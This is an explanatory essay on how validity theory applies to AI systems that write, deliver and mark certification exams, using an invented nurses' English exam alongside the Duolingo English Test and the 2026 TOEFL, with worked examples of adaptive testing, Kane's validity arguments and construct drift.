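# What validity theory demands of AI systems that certify human competence

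## How AI systems test people and issue certificates

A certificate of competence is an organisation's statement that a person can do something to a set standard, such as follow lectures in English or nurse the sick. The organisation that issues the certificate and is responsible for it, called the certifier, normally relies on an examination. Traditionally, people wrote the questions, conducted the oral part and marked the answers. AI systems now do much of this work, and some of the results determine who may study, work or practise a profession.

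Psychometrics is the science of measuring knowledge, abilities and other mental attributes. Validity theory is the branch that deals with what a test score can justify. Its main ideas took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues recount in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Although these ideas predate language models by decades, they still apply to an AI examiner because they concern what a score means, not who or what produced it.

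### The jobs AI does in an examination

AI now has a role in nearly every stage of testing. In *The Computational Assessment Stack*, von Davier (2026) describes its use in drafting questions, assembling them into tests, delivering the tests, scoring complex answers and monitoring quality. She works for Duolingo, which sells such a test, and writes as a builder of these systems. Five jobs matter most here, and people can check some of them far more closely than others.

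A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes hundreds of questions from a specification before any candidate arrives. Reviewers can read every question before it is used.

The software chooses the next question within moments during the exam, so nobody can approve each choice. People set the rules beforehand and study the records afterwards. Much the same is true of spoken tests in which software acts as the examiner and follows up on what the candidate has just said. Reviewers can read the follow-ups beforehand if the software picks them from a prepared list, but not if it writes them during the test.

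An AI marker is a model that scores candidates' written, spoken or practical answers. A certifier can check its marks against human marks on a sample of answers. Paying a person to mark every answer as well would undo most of the saving from using AI. Software can also flag odd behaviour in a recording, which a person can then review to decide whether the candidate cheated.

Von Davier concedes that nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular question. A certifier can still log the inputs, the model version, the checks that the question passed or failed, and the decision to admit it. An auditor can use this log to trace a bad question to its origin, but the log is not evidence that the remaining questions are good, as she acknowledges about her own scheme.

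Sarah Hughes, who directs research on assessment and validity at the test company Pearson, told an admissions conference that a test should use AI only where AI makes it stronger (Martin, *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, 2026). Speakers there also wanted people to remain accountable for the decisions.

### An invented exam for nurses, and some basic terms

This invented example will recur in later sections. A country with several official languages trains nurses in all of them, but its hospitals keep records and hand over patients in English. The nursing council, the certifier, registers nurses only if they pass an English exam that AI runs almost entirely. A language model writes the questions, and adaptive software picks them one by one. The candidate then talks to a simulated patient and writes a handover note for the next shift, and an AI marker scores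 both. The result is a number from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 60.

UK Visas and Immigration's *Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)* (2020, updated June 2026) requires a test of reading, writing, speaking and listening for the Health and Care Worker visa. In the United States, ECFMG (2025), which certifies foreign-trained doctors, requires everyone who applies through its 2026 Pathways, including native English speakers, to pass the medical version of the Occupational English Test.

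The *construct* is the competence that the certifier wants the test to measure. For the nurses, it is the ability to understand and use English well enough to care for patients safely.

*Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of that competence. The nurses' exam would have this fault if it never asked anyone to follow a hurried telephone call. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, criticised Duolingo's English test on these grounds, arguing that a commitment to automatic question writing and scoring limits how fully the test can cover academic English. ETS, which owns the competing TOEFL test, published the report, so the source has an interest in the dispute. The argument is still easy to follow, since a company that wants machines to write and mark the whole test will lean towards tasks that machines can handle.

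*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores that comes from something other than the competence being tested. For example, two nurses may speak equally good English, but one loses five points because they have never used a headset. Irrelevant factors can also raise a score, and Peh and colleagues point to a strong new case, in which a candidate copies an AI's answer.

*Reliability* is the consistency of scores, or how far a nurse would get the same result on another day with other questions. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and defines reliability as the true scores' share of the total variance. If the nurses' true scores have a variance of 100 and error adds 25, reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. The standard formula for doubling a test's length with similar questions is twice the old reliability divided by one plus the old reliability, which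 gives 0.89 here. A reliable exam can still be invalid. An exam that measured typing speed could give very consistent scores but provide the council with no evidence of a nurse's English.

The *cut score* is the lowest passing score, here 60. Certifiers often set it by the Angoff method, in which judges picture a barely competent candidate and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If the judges' average estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the cut score for those three is their sum, 1.9 marks.

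A *high-stakes use* of a test result is one with serious consequences for the candidate or for other people, such as registering the candidate as a nurse. If a language school used the same exam to sort its students into classes, that use would be low-stakes, because a wrong result would only put a student in the wrong class for a week. Validity is also a property of how a test is used, not of the test itself. It is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of the scores.

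### Adaptive testing, step by step

On a paper exam a strong candidate spends much of the time on questions that are too easy, and a weak one on questions that are too hard. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each next question from the candidate's answers so far. To do that it needs a single scale for people and questions, which item response theory supplies ("item" is the psychometrician's word for a question). Its two-parameter logistic model gives the chance of a right answer:

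$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-a(\theta - b)]}$$

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. By convention, the average candidate has θ = 0, and a candidate one standard deviation above average has θ = 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, whatever a is. For a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a candidate at θ = 1 answers correctly with probability 0.82 and a candidate at θ = −1 with probability 0.18. Test makers estimate a and b from the answers of earlier candidates.

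Suppose the nurses' exam reports scores as 60 + 10θ, where θ is ability, and is hard enough that an average candidate scores at the cut score of 60. Before the first question, the software has no information about the nurse, so it assumes a bell curve of possible abilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each answer, it reweights every possible ability by the chance that a person of that ability would have answered that way. The mean of the new curve is the ability estimate, and the curve's standard deviation is the standard error.

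The software must also choose which questions to ask, usually by Fisher information, which measures how much a question narrows the ability estimate for a candidate at a given level. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P), so a question is most useful when the candidate has an even chance of getting it right.

The nurse answers the first question (a = 1.5, b = 0) correctly, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.53. The software can now choose from three questions. The first (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) provides 0.56 units of information at the current estimate. The second discriminates just as well but is much too hard (b = 2), so it provides 0.20. The third has the right difficulty but discriminates poorly (a = 0.8), so it provides only 0.16. The software asks the first of these because it provides the most information. The nurse gets it wrong, the estimate drops, and the software returns to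 a question of average difficulty, which the nurse answers correctly.

| Question | a | b | Answer | Ability estimate | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | right | 0.53 | 65.3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.12 | 61.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | right | 0.41 | 64.1 | 6.5 |

A score of 64.1 would be a pass, but after three questions there is roughly one chance in four that the nurse's ability lies below the cut score. The test therefore continues until it meets a stopping rule, which in the invented exam is a standard error of 3 points or a total of 40 questions. The standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information, and a question with a = 1.5 adds at most 0.5625 to that total, so about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to reach 3 points.

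If the software always chose the most informative question, everyone would see the same few questions and they would soon leak, so real tests limit how often any question appears. The formula also gives a very weak candidate almost no chance of answering correctly, which is wrong for multiple choice, where anyone can guess. A three-parameter version corrects this by adding a minimum chance of success.

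These calculations assume that a and b are the same for every candidate. Nydick and Lockwood (2024), in *An Overview of Duolingo English Test Administration and Scoring*, call this the critical assumption behind adaptive testing. If a question is harder for nurses with one mother tongue than for equally able nurses with another, the software will underrate the first group and use estimates that are too low to choose their later questions.

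### The Duolingo English Test

The main system in use is the Duolingo English Test, which the language-learning company launched in 2016. Candidates take it on their own computer at any time, and it lasts about an hour. The company's latest technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), describes how it works and was written entirely by Duolingo staff.

Language-testing specialists design each of the 13 task types and try out variants on volunteers. AI engineers then write the instructions that a model follows to generate questions in bulk. For one reading task, the company used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write the passages and answer options. Automatic filters remove faulty or offensive material. Subject experts then read every question, edit it where necessary and check its facts, and two or three other reviewers judge whether it is fair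 to candidates of different backgrounds. The pool is so large that two sittings are unlikely to share a question.

A sitting opens with 15 to 18 quick items in which the candidate decides whether a word is real English or made up. These take five seconds each and give the software a first estimate of the candidate's ability before the slower reading and listening tasks. A right answer typically brings a harder question. Nydick and Lockwood add that the software draws each question at random from a suitable set, so that the best questions aren't overused. The ability estimate is the same kind of average as in the nurses' example.

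Duolingo's accounts of the stopping rule do not quite match. According to the manual, the adaptive part ends when it passes a maximum number of minutes or questions, provided that the candidate has answered a minimum number of questions. According to the *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026), the number of questions depends on the system's confidence in the score. The two rules may well operate together, but the difference matters to an auditor because a test that stops at a time limit can leave some candidates with a less certain score than others.

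Most writing and speaking tasks are not adaptive. The exception is a simulated conversation, in which the software chooses each prompt based on the candidate's earlier replies. The conversation has six to eight questions of 35 seconds each, according to the 2026 guide for teachers. Part of the mark depends on how many expected points the candidate covers.

AI marks all answers on Duolingo's test, with one model for speech and another for writing, according to the company's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026). The models predict a mark from measured features of the answer, whereas an examiner would read or listen to it. These features include the share of advanced words for vocabulary, words per second for fluency, and a speech recogniser's confidence in its own transcript for pronunciation. The pronunciation feature could be a source of construct-irrelevant variance, since a recogniser may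 have lower confidence in its transcript of an accent that human listeners understand easily. The company compared the models' marks with those of trained human raters on 2,460 sittings for writing and 1,922 for speaking. Candidates receive a score from 10 to 160 in steps of five, the average of their marks for reading, writing, listening and speaking.

Candidates film their room, their ears and their screen with a phone, and software looks for impostors, outside help and faked video. According to Duolingo's May 2026 account of its security, a human proctor then reviews the recording of every sitting. Results go out only after the proctor approves. The proctor vouches for who took the test and under what conditions, but no person routinely judges how good the candidate's English was. Universities do receive a recording of one spoken answer and a copy of one written answer, which their staff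 can judge for themselves.

The 2026 guides list the same 13 task types as the 2025 manual. The test changed more in the year after July 2024, when it dropped a task in which candidates read sentences aloud and added a simulated conversation. Its name and 10 to 160 scale stayed the same throughout.

In July 2025 Duolingo counted more than 5,900 academic programmes that accepted the test, and it now counts more than 6,500 programmes and institutions, though not every programme at a given university takes part. UC San Diego opened its graduate admissions to the test from the autumn 2026 cycle (*English Language Proficiency Update*). The test appeals to candidates who cannot easily reach a test centre. WTOP (2026) interviewed one of them, Kichemy Dorcena, a student from Haiti who lived in a capital largely controlled by armed gangs and could hardly have reached either of the country's two centres.

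The British government has stricter rules for visas. UK Visas and Immigration accepts only tests taken at an approved location, and Duolingo is not among its approved providers. *Can at-home English tests be trusted for consequential decisions?* (2026), from Duolingo's competitor Cambridge English, calls for stronger safeguards wherever home tests inform life-changing decisions.

### Other certificates in 2026

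ETS launched a revised version of TOEFL, its long-established English test for university applicants, on 21 January 2026, according to its *One Year After Announcing Updates, TOEFL iBT* (2026). The new test is shorter and relies more on AI for scoring, and humans don't read every answer. In *2026 TOEFL iBT*, staff at Sabancı University in Turkey questioned whether the scoring is transparent and fair, and whether a shorter test can measure every skill reliably. Cutting questions makes scores less precise unless the remaining questions suit each candidate better.

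Peh and colleagues have designed a different kind of certificate, the SIAA Standard, for employers who want to know how well someone works with an AI assistant. Candidates use a live assistant during the test, so they can paste the task into it and submit its reply, in which case the score measures the AI. Duolingo and ETS try to prevent this problem entirely.

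## The argument behind a certificate

A certificate's issuer asks other people to accept a conclusion that goes well beyond what the candidate did in the exam. The nursing council concludes from one sitting of the invented exam that a candidate can use English safely on any ward in the country. Validation tests whether evidence supports that conclusion.

### Why validity belongs to a use of scores

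Validity belongs to a particular use of scores, because the same scores can justify one conclusion but not another. Suppose two nurses score 71 and 69 on an English test, each with a standard error of 3 points. Both are well above the pass mark of 60, so the council has good reason to register them. A hospital would have much less reason to promote the first nurse over the second because of those scores. The difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the nurse who scored 69 has the better English. English is also only a small part of what a ward manager needs.

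NABP, the association of pharmacy boards behind the US licensing exam for pharmacists, takes the same position on its own scores. It holds that they support one claim, that a person is or is not competent for entry-level practice, and that any other use is unsupported and therefore not valid. That would include a pharmacy chain ranking its applicants by score.

Three American professional associations included this idea in the 2014 edition of their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which defines validity in terms of both the interpretation of scores and their use. Chapelle and Voss explain in *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment* that interpretation has to come before use. The council cannot defend a pass mark of 60 until it has shown that the scores reflect ability in English.

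### From correlation to five kinds of evidence

Specialists took decades to reach that definition. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, a history from Cambridge Assessment, quotes the psychologist Truman Kelley, who in 1927 described the problem of validity as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". Researchers of the time usually answered his question by correlating test scores with some outside measure, called a criterion. J. P. Guilford went as far as to call a test valid for anything with which it correlates (1946). By that rule, parents' income would be a valid test of English wherever richer families buy better English lessons. The criterion may also be faulty. If the council checked its exam against ward supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors marked nurses down for their accents, a high correlation would show only that the exam had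 the same bias.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of attributes that have no trustworthy criterion. A researcher starts from a theory of the attribute, derives predictions from it and checks them. If the nursing exam measures English, nurses who have worked on English-speaking wards should do better than equally experienced nurses who have not, and exam scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other listening tests than with scores on arithmetic tests. If the correlation with arithmetic is stronger, either the theory or the exam is wrong.

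Textbooks then treated content validity, criterion validity and construct validity as separate kinds. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in 1989 that all three were evidence for a single judgement about what scores mean and whether the actions based on them are appropriate. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, added that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it. An AI-run exam may therefore need a new judgement each time the vendor changes the model. Messick (1995) also insisted that performance assessments, in which candidates carry out a task instead of choosing an answer, need checks for validity and fairness like any other test. The nursing exam therefore needs these checks even if its simulated patient is realistic.

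Messick divided his single judgement into six aspects, which a National Academies report lists as content, substantive, structural, generalizable, external and consequential. The 2014 *Standards* regroup much of the same ground as five sources of evidence. Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, give an example of each, and most carry over easily to the nurses:

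- *Test content.* Nurses and language teachers judge whether the tasks cover the English that a ward requires.
- *Response processes.* Researchers study how candidates arrive at their answers, for instance by tracking their eyes as they read. With an AI marker, they also need to know what in a handover note moves the mark.
- *Internal structure.* Statisticians look for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that candidates of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success on a question.
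- *Relations to other variables.* The council compares scores with other measures, such as grades in a course taught in English.
- *Consequences.* The council finds out what happens when people act on the scores, though theorists still dispute whether this belongs to validity, and Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, would keep the meaning of scores and their use apart.

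### Kane's two arguments

A certifier cannot tell from a list of five sources of evidence which matters most for a particular exam. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the profession had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence but little on which kind to collect, and warned that certifiers would therefore gather whatever was easiest. He compared them to the pilot in an old joke who has lost radio and compass but tells the passengers they are making excellent time. AI has made the easiest evidence more tempting, because a computer can compare an AI marker with human examiners on a hundred thousand stored answers overnight, whereas following a few hundred nurses onto the wards takes years.

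Michael Kane's remedy was to write out two arguments. The *interpretive argument* sets out every step from the candidate's answers to the decision, with the assumptions behind each step. The *validity argument* is the case for or against believing the first. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) renamed the first one the interpretation/use argument to make clear that it covers both the interpretation and the use of scores.

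Michael Kane's 1990 example is a college that uses an algebra test to send new students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus students need algebra, that the test measures the right algebra without serious error, and that the cut score separates students who know enough from those who don't. Writing this down exposes two more assumptions that are easy to miss, that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who go straight to calculus would gain little from it. If the remedial course is useless, the college cannot justify its placements, even if the test is precise.

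For a certificate, the interpretive argument normally has four links:

1. *Scoring* takes the council from what the nurse did to a mark for it.
2. *Generalisation* takes it from these marks to the score the nurse would get on average with other questions, on other days and from other markers.
3. *Extrapolation* takes it from performance in the exam to the use of English at work.
4. *Decision* takes it from there to registering the nurse or refusing.

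Carol Chapelle and colleagues divided the chain more finely in 2008, using six links for the TOEFL, as Burstein and LaFlair recount. One of the links they added, explanation, is the step from a consistent score to the competence that produced it. An AI marker can score consistently and still fail at this step by rewarding the wrong thing.

### Inside one link

Kane's approach draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin for the structure of each link. Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) describes how people justify claims outside formal logic. Suppose a nurse writes a handover note and the AI marker gives it 14 out of 20. The *claim* is that the note deserves 14 under the council's marking criteria. The *warrant* is the general rule that justifies moving from the note to the mark, here that the AI marker applies the criteria as a trained examiner would. The warrant needs *backing*, such as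 a study in which experienced examiners and the AI marked the same 500 notes. A *qualifier* states how strong the claim is, say plus or minus 1.5 marks. *Rebuttals* are circumstances in which the rule fails. For example, the candidate may have copied the note from a chatbot, the vendor may have changed the model since the study, or the AI marker may reward length.

The council can test the last of these by padding 100 notes with sentences that repeat what each note already contains, then running both versions through the AI marker. An examiner would give the padded notes no extra marks, and might deduct some, because a nurse coming on shift has to find the essentials quickly. If the AI gives them two more marks on average, the warrant fails for long-winded notes. The 500-note study could easily have failed to reveal this, because the nurses with the best English may also have written the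 longest notes, in which case a marker that counted words would agree with the examiners quite well.

This worry is as old as automated marking. Burstein and LaFlair describe the first such system, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade (1966), which relied on the fourth root of an essay's word count. In 2002 Powers and colleagues invited people to trick e-rater, the essay marker that ETS used, into giving scores that were too high or too low. Long, repetitive essays were among those that distorted its scores. The challenge is a good model for finding rebuttals because it gave people a reason to look for them.

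### The nurses' exam, link by link

The same treatment of all four links gives the council a research plan.

| Link | What the council concludes | Assumption that AI makes doubtful | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The nurse's answers deserve their marks | The marker responds only to the English, and the English is the nurse's own | Agreement with examiners; re-marking identical answers under different names; trials in which an AI sits the exam |
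| Generalisation | The nurse would score about the same on another occasion | Questions are equally hard for equally able nurses of every mother tongue, and this month's marker matches last month's | DIF analysis; repeat sittings; re-marking a fixed set of old answers after each model update |
| Extrapolation | The nurse can use English this well at work | Tasks that software can write and mark cover the English that wards need | Expert review of the tasks; comparison of scores with later performance on wards |
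| Decision | The nurse should join the register | A score of 60 still marks the boundary of safe English after changes to tasks or marker | A new round of standard-setting; follow-up of nurses who barely passed; records of complaints and appeals |

The standard error that adaptive software reports covers only part of the generalisation link. It shows how much the score might change with different questions, provided that the statistical model of those questions is right, but it leaves out variation in the simulated patient. A language model that makes up the patient's replies during the exam may be clear with one nurse and confusing with the next. Suppose this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points to the 3 points the software already reports. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. For a nurse who scores 62,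 the chance that their real level is below 60 rises from about 25% to about 34%.

The council would discover this only if the same nurses took the conversation twice. Certifiers usually skip such studies because they are expensive, but that is no reason to think the error is small.

The extrapolation link has a similar gap. Chapelle and Voss note that speaking to an interactive program can produce different scores from speaking face to face. Familiarity with the format can also affect scores. In the United States Medical Licensing Examination, candidates improved over the first several simulated tasks of a session, which looks more like getting used to the format than learning medicine. A nurse who has practised with chatbots for months could have the same advantage over one who first meets a simulated patient in the exam.

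At the decision link, the council does not have to predict how well each nurse will perform, because a licence is meant to keep out people who lack something essential. Holding one does not guarantee that someone will be a good nurse, since nursing also takes diligence and physical skill. A failing score therefore supports a stronger conclusion than a passing one.

AI weakens the conclusion drawn from a pass, which is the result hospitals rely on, more than the conclusion drawn from a fail. Suppose that 70 of every 100 candidates have adequate English, and that the exam passes 90% of them and 10% of the others. Then 66 people pass, and 3 of them, or one in 22, lack adequate English. Suppose that some of the weaker candidates then get covert help from a chatbot, which raises the pass rate among all those without adequate English to 40%. Now 75 people pass, and 12 of them, or about one in six,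 lack adequate English. Among those who fail, the share with inadequate English drops only from 79% to 72%.

### Later versions of the approach

In 2010 Lyle Bachman and Adrian Palmer reversed Kane's order in what they called an assessment use argument. They asked test developers to begin with the consequences they want, then work back through the decisions, the interpretations of scores and the records of performance, making a claim at each stage. The nursing council would start by asking whether the exam will make care safer, and for whom, and would choose the tasks last. A company that begins with the tasks its software can mark, as Cushing suspects of Duolingo, works in the opposite direction.

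Huggins-Manley and colleagues (2022) argued that fairness needs its own argument alongside the validity argument. Kane's chain has room for one idea of fairness, that scores should mean the same thing for every group, but people with a stake in an exam may hold other ideas. A nurse could accept that the marker is equally accurate for all language groups and still find it unfair that no person heard her speak, or that her college had no computers to practise on. A certifier that looked only at the accuracy of scores would miss these objections. Huggins-Manley and colleagues applied their method to software that rated how employable job applicants seemed in video interviews, where applicants and employers can easily disagree about what is fair.

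Burstein and LaFlair, who both work for Duolingo, connected the chain to AI specialists' rules for responsible use, including the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They assign each safeguard to a link. For example, human review of AI-written questions supports the explanation link, and checks on the accuracy of AI marks support the scoring link. They also distinguish harms that weaken a link, such as biased marking, from wider harms, such as large models' energy use or the loss of markers' jobs. An auditor can use this scheme to identify which claim a safeguard protects.

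Safeguards should be judged by their results, because human reviewers may read every question and still miss one that is unusually hard for speakers of one language. Burstein and LaFlair's examples from Duolingo's own test all describe practices that support a link in the argument. None describes a link that failed, or a result that would have made the company withdraw a claim.

### Two objections

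A long-standing criticism of argument-based validation is that the certifier writes the argument, chooses the evidence and judges whether it suffices, so it can assemble a case for whatever it already wants to do. Kane anticipated this and described two stages of work, modelled on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. The developers first build a plausible argument, which they naturally favour at this stage. Then they must put it through empirical tests that it could fail, beginning with its most doubtful assumptions. Kane also did not want them merely to answer critics, because they would end up responding to whoever complained loudest.

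His reasoning about doubtful assumptions also explains why the weakest link limits confidence in the whole argument. The chance that every link holds cannot exceed the chance that the least certain one does. If the council is 95% sure of its scoring but only 50% sure that exam performance carries over to the ward, it cannot be more than 50% sure of its conclusion. Double-marking another thousand notes could make the scoring more certain, but it would not raise that limit.

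This rule is sound, but Kane could not make anyone follow it. *How do validity experts conceptualise argumentation?* reports interviews with 16 validity specialists in health education, who regarded validity, in theory, as a social argument that depends on its setting. A social argument needs someone who can argue back, and a technical manual written by a company's own staff does not provide that person. The reply to the objection therefore works only where someone with no stake in the result helps to choose the rebuttals and can publish the findings.

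The other objection is that validity theory gives too little guidance on how much evidence is enough. One contribution to the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* identifies this as the part of modern theory that most hinders practice, because neither the 2014 *Standards* nor most leading theorists explain how to weigh the evidence into an overall judgement. Kane conceded in 2006 that validity theory had produced better general frameworks than guidance on particular cases. The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the main US survey of school achievement, has used that passage in a presentation.

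Shepard (2016) defended Kane's method against the related complaint that validity has become too broad to be practical. She replied that the method identifies the claims that most need investigation, including claims about unintended consequences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, recommends it for much the same reason. Both are right that the method helps a certifier decide what to investigate first, but that doesn't settle when the certifier has investigated enough.

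The stopping point has to come from a judgement about harm. Suppose the council decides that registering a nurse with unsafe English is nine times as bad as turning away a nurse whose English is fine. If p is the probability that a passing candidate's English is adequate, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) from registering the candidate and p from refusing. Registration is the better choice only when p is above 90%. In the example of covert chatbot help, p was 95% before the cheating began and 84% afterwards, so the same exam with the same cut score would have justified registration before the cheating but not after. Validity theory cannot supply the figure of nine, so the council has to set it, preferably before seeing results that might tempt it to choose a more convenient one.

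## Expert review of whether a test still covers the competence

The nursing council cannot extrapolate from exam scores to performance on the ward if the exam leaves out much of the English that nurses use there. People who know the work can compare the exam with it and report what is missing. Psychometricians call their findings content evidence.

### How experts produce content evidence

Researchers start by studying the work. For the nurses' exam, they would follow nurses on a sample of wards, record each time they used English, and ask senior staff which mistakes could harm a patient. Language testers call this setting the target language use domain. The council then turns the findings into a test specification, which sets the kinds of task, the share of marks for each, the length and difficulty of the texts, and the marking criteria. Finally, a panel of nurses and language teachers reads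 a sample of the finished questions. The panel should include nobody who wrote them, and its members should decide which part of the work each question represents before they see which part it was meant to represent.

Suppose the council gets these results:

| Use of English | Share of the time nurses spend using English (%) | Share of exam marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with patients and families | 35 | 40 |
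| Phone calls and spoken handovers | 25 | 10 |
| Reading charts and instructions | 20 | 30 |
| Writing notes | 20 | 20 |

A simple measure of fit is the sum of the smaller figure in each row, which is 35 + 10 + 20 + 20, or 85 out of 100. The missing 15 points all come from phone calls and spoken handovers. The panel might want to give calls even more weight than their 25% share of time, because a call about a drug dose may last only a minute and still be the most dangerous use of English in the shift.

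An expert panel can notice that an exam leaves out phone calls, which statistical analysis of candidates' answers can't show because nobody has answered the missing questions. But the panel can't tell from reading the questions how candidates arrive at their answers, how accurately the marker scores them, or whether those who pass do well on the wards. Its members may also share a blind spot, for example if they all trained in English.

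### A comparison of the Duolingo test with TOEFL

Cushing's report for ETS shows the strengths and limits of this method. Cushing, a language-testing specialist at Georgia State University, used public documents and practice tests to compare the Duolingo test with the pre-2026 TOEFL. She took her criteria from ETS's own validity argument for TOEFL, although Duolingo makes similar claims for its test. The criteria were that the content should resemble what students meet at university, the tasks and marking criteria should suit academic English, and candidates should need academic language skills to answer.

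The largest difference was in listening. TOEFL candidates heard about 16 minutes of speech, including lectures of around five minutes. Duolingo candidates heard between five and nine minutes, depending on which of Cushing's figures are added, in stretches of less than 30 seconds each. TOEFL's reading passages were about 700 words long and Duolingo's about 220. TOEFL also asked candidates to write and speak about material they had just read or heard, as students do, while Duolingo asked them to draw on their own ideas and experience. The two tests were most alike in speaking, and neither tested conversation with another person.

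Cushing also worked through Duolingo's listening questions to see what they required. In one, the candidate plays a student who wants a friend's advice on whether to study abroad, hears the friend's greeting and chooses a reply. The right reply nearly repeats the written description of the scene, so a candidate can choose it by reading alone. She found the same problem in most of the listening conversations she tried, and concluded that the test could not reliably measure the listening that university study requires.

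This is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show how candidates behave. Duolingo could give the same questions to a group of candidates with the sound off. If they chose the right reply nearly as often as other candidates, the questions would be measuring reading. Some of Cushing's other evidence is thin. She judged TOEFL's reading texts more complex than Duolingo's from two passages per test, and one Duolingo passage was harder than one TOEFL passage by both of her readability formulas.

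Duolingo's technical manual of July 2025, published three months after the ETS report, is the closest thing to a reply from the company. Naismith and colleagues concede that some tasks, such as deciding whether a word is real, bear little resemblance to what people do outside a test. They defend the mixture because quick tasks measure ability efficiently and more realistic ones broaden the coverage. They also describe sessions in which volunteers think aloud while answering, which is the right kind of evidence for settling Cushing's doubts about listening. Cushing had acknowledged that Duolingo did not claim to test academic English, but Duolingo now claims in the manual that the test assesses both general and academic English, which makes her criticism more relevant. Duolingo has also publicised a University of Hawaiʻi study of how its scores relate to student performance, but that study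 does not address what the test contains.

According to the manual, the overall score predicts a candidate's true listening level better than the listening score does, at 0.98 against 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. This could be because the listening tasks measure little that is specific to listening, but it would also happen if people who are good at one English skill were usually good at the others. The company acknowledges the limitation but reports separate scores because users want them and governments require them.

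Cushing's evidence that automation narrows the Duolingo test is mixed, because the short texts and writing tasks result at least as much from the test's one-hour length. Stronger support comes from the TOEFL, which ETS has now changed in the same way. Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, found that the January 2026 version cut academic reading passages from about 700 words to about 200, removed the writing task that drew on a text and a lecture, and relied mainly on automated marking. It also added a task, already used by Duolingo, in which candidates fill in the missing letters of words. They called this a "substantial construct shift" and warned universities not to treat new and old scores as equivalent.

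ETS maintains that the core purpose of its test is the same, and that more varied tasks give students more chances to show what they can do. In *TOEFL iBT® Updates Coming January 2026*, a notice to test users, Agrawal also promised that the test would keep its academic rigour. But Cushing had singled out long passages and tasks that combine reading, listening and writing as making TOEFL more academic than its rival.

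All of these judges had a sponsor with a commercial interest. Ren and Blackhurst wrote for IELTS, which competes with both tests, and Cushing had earlier compared Duolingo's test with IELTS for the same organisation in *Comparison of IELTS Academic and Duolingo English Test* (Cushing and Ren, 2022). Readers can check minutes of listening and words per passage for themselves, but judgements about what a question measures need a panel that none of the companies pays.

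### When the work changes

Even a sound review goes out of date. *Construct drift* happens when the competence that scores reflect comes to differ from the one the certificate names. The work may change while the test stays the same, the pool of questions may change as models generate more of them, or the marker may begin to reward different features of an answer.

*When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) examines English tests for university applicants, which assume that students work alone even though they now read, draft, translate and revise with AI. Gui, who works at the testing company Measurement Incorporated, uses the term *AI-mediated construct drift* for cases where AI changes the communicative abilities people need in the real setting, but the tasks, marking criteria and interpretations of scores still assume unaided work. The term excludes instability in the scores themselves,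 such as a question that becomes easier over the years.

Routine monitoring can miss this kind of drift. Suppose hospitals adopt software that drafts written notes, and writing notes falls from 20% to 5% of the time nurses spend using English, while checking the drafts takes up the other 15%. The fit between the exam and the work drops from 85 to 70, although the questions haven't changed. Reliability and agreement between markers stay the same, so only a new study of the wards would reveal the problem.

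Gui identifies six links that AI use in the real setting weakens. They divide the council's four-link argument more finely, and each has a counterpart in the nurses' exam:

| Link | Why AI use weakens it | In the nurses' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the real setting | It assumes that people work without AI | The ward study predates the note-drafting software |
| Choice of tasks | Tasks that ban AI may cover only part of the work | Candidates write a note from nothing, but at work they correct a draft |
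| Scoring | The criteria ignore new skills, such as catching an AI's mistake | Nobody earns marks for spotting an error in a draft |
| Explanation | If the test allows AI, scores may also reflect skill with the tool | A nurse who uses an assistant every day gains marks that have little to do with English |
| Extrapolation | Performance without AI may not carry over to work with it | A good writer may still approve faulty drafts too quickly |
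| Use of scores | Institutions may take an unaided score as proof of full readiness | A hospital assumes that a nurse who scored 75 can supervise the software |

Gui presents construct drift as a hypothesis, in a conceptual paper without new data. The immediate lesson is about how to label scores, since today's scores can support a claim of "unaided academic English proficiency" better than one of "readiness to communicate at university". The argument does not imply that English proficiency has stopped mattering, that existing tests are meaningless, that every use of AI in academic work is legitimate, or that every test should now allow AI.

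For claims about work done with AI, Gui proposes *bounded AI mediation*. Every candidate would use the same assistant, with the same model version, instructions and time limits. The assistant might explain a word, summarise a paragraph or point out where a draft is hard to follow, but it would not write the answer. The system would log every exchange, but Gui treats the logs as evidence that still needs validating and would not automatically turn them into marks.

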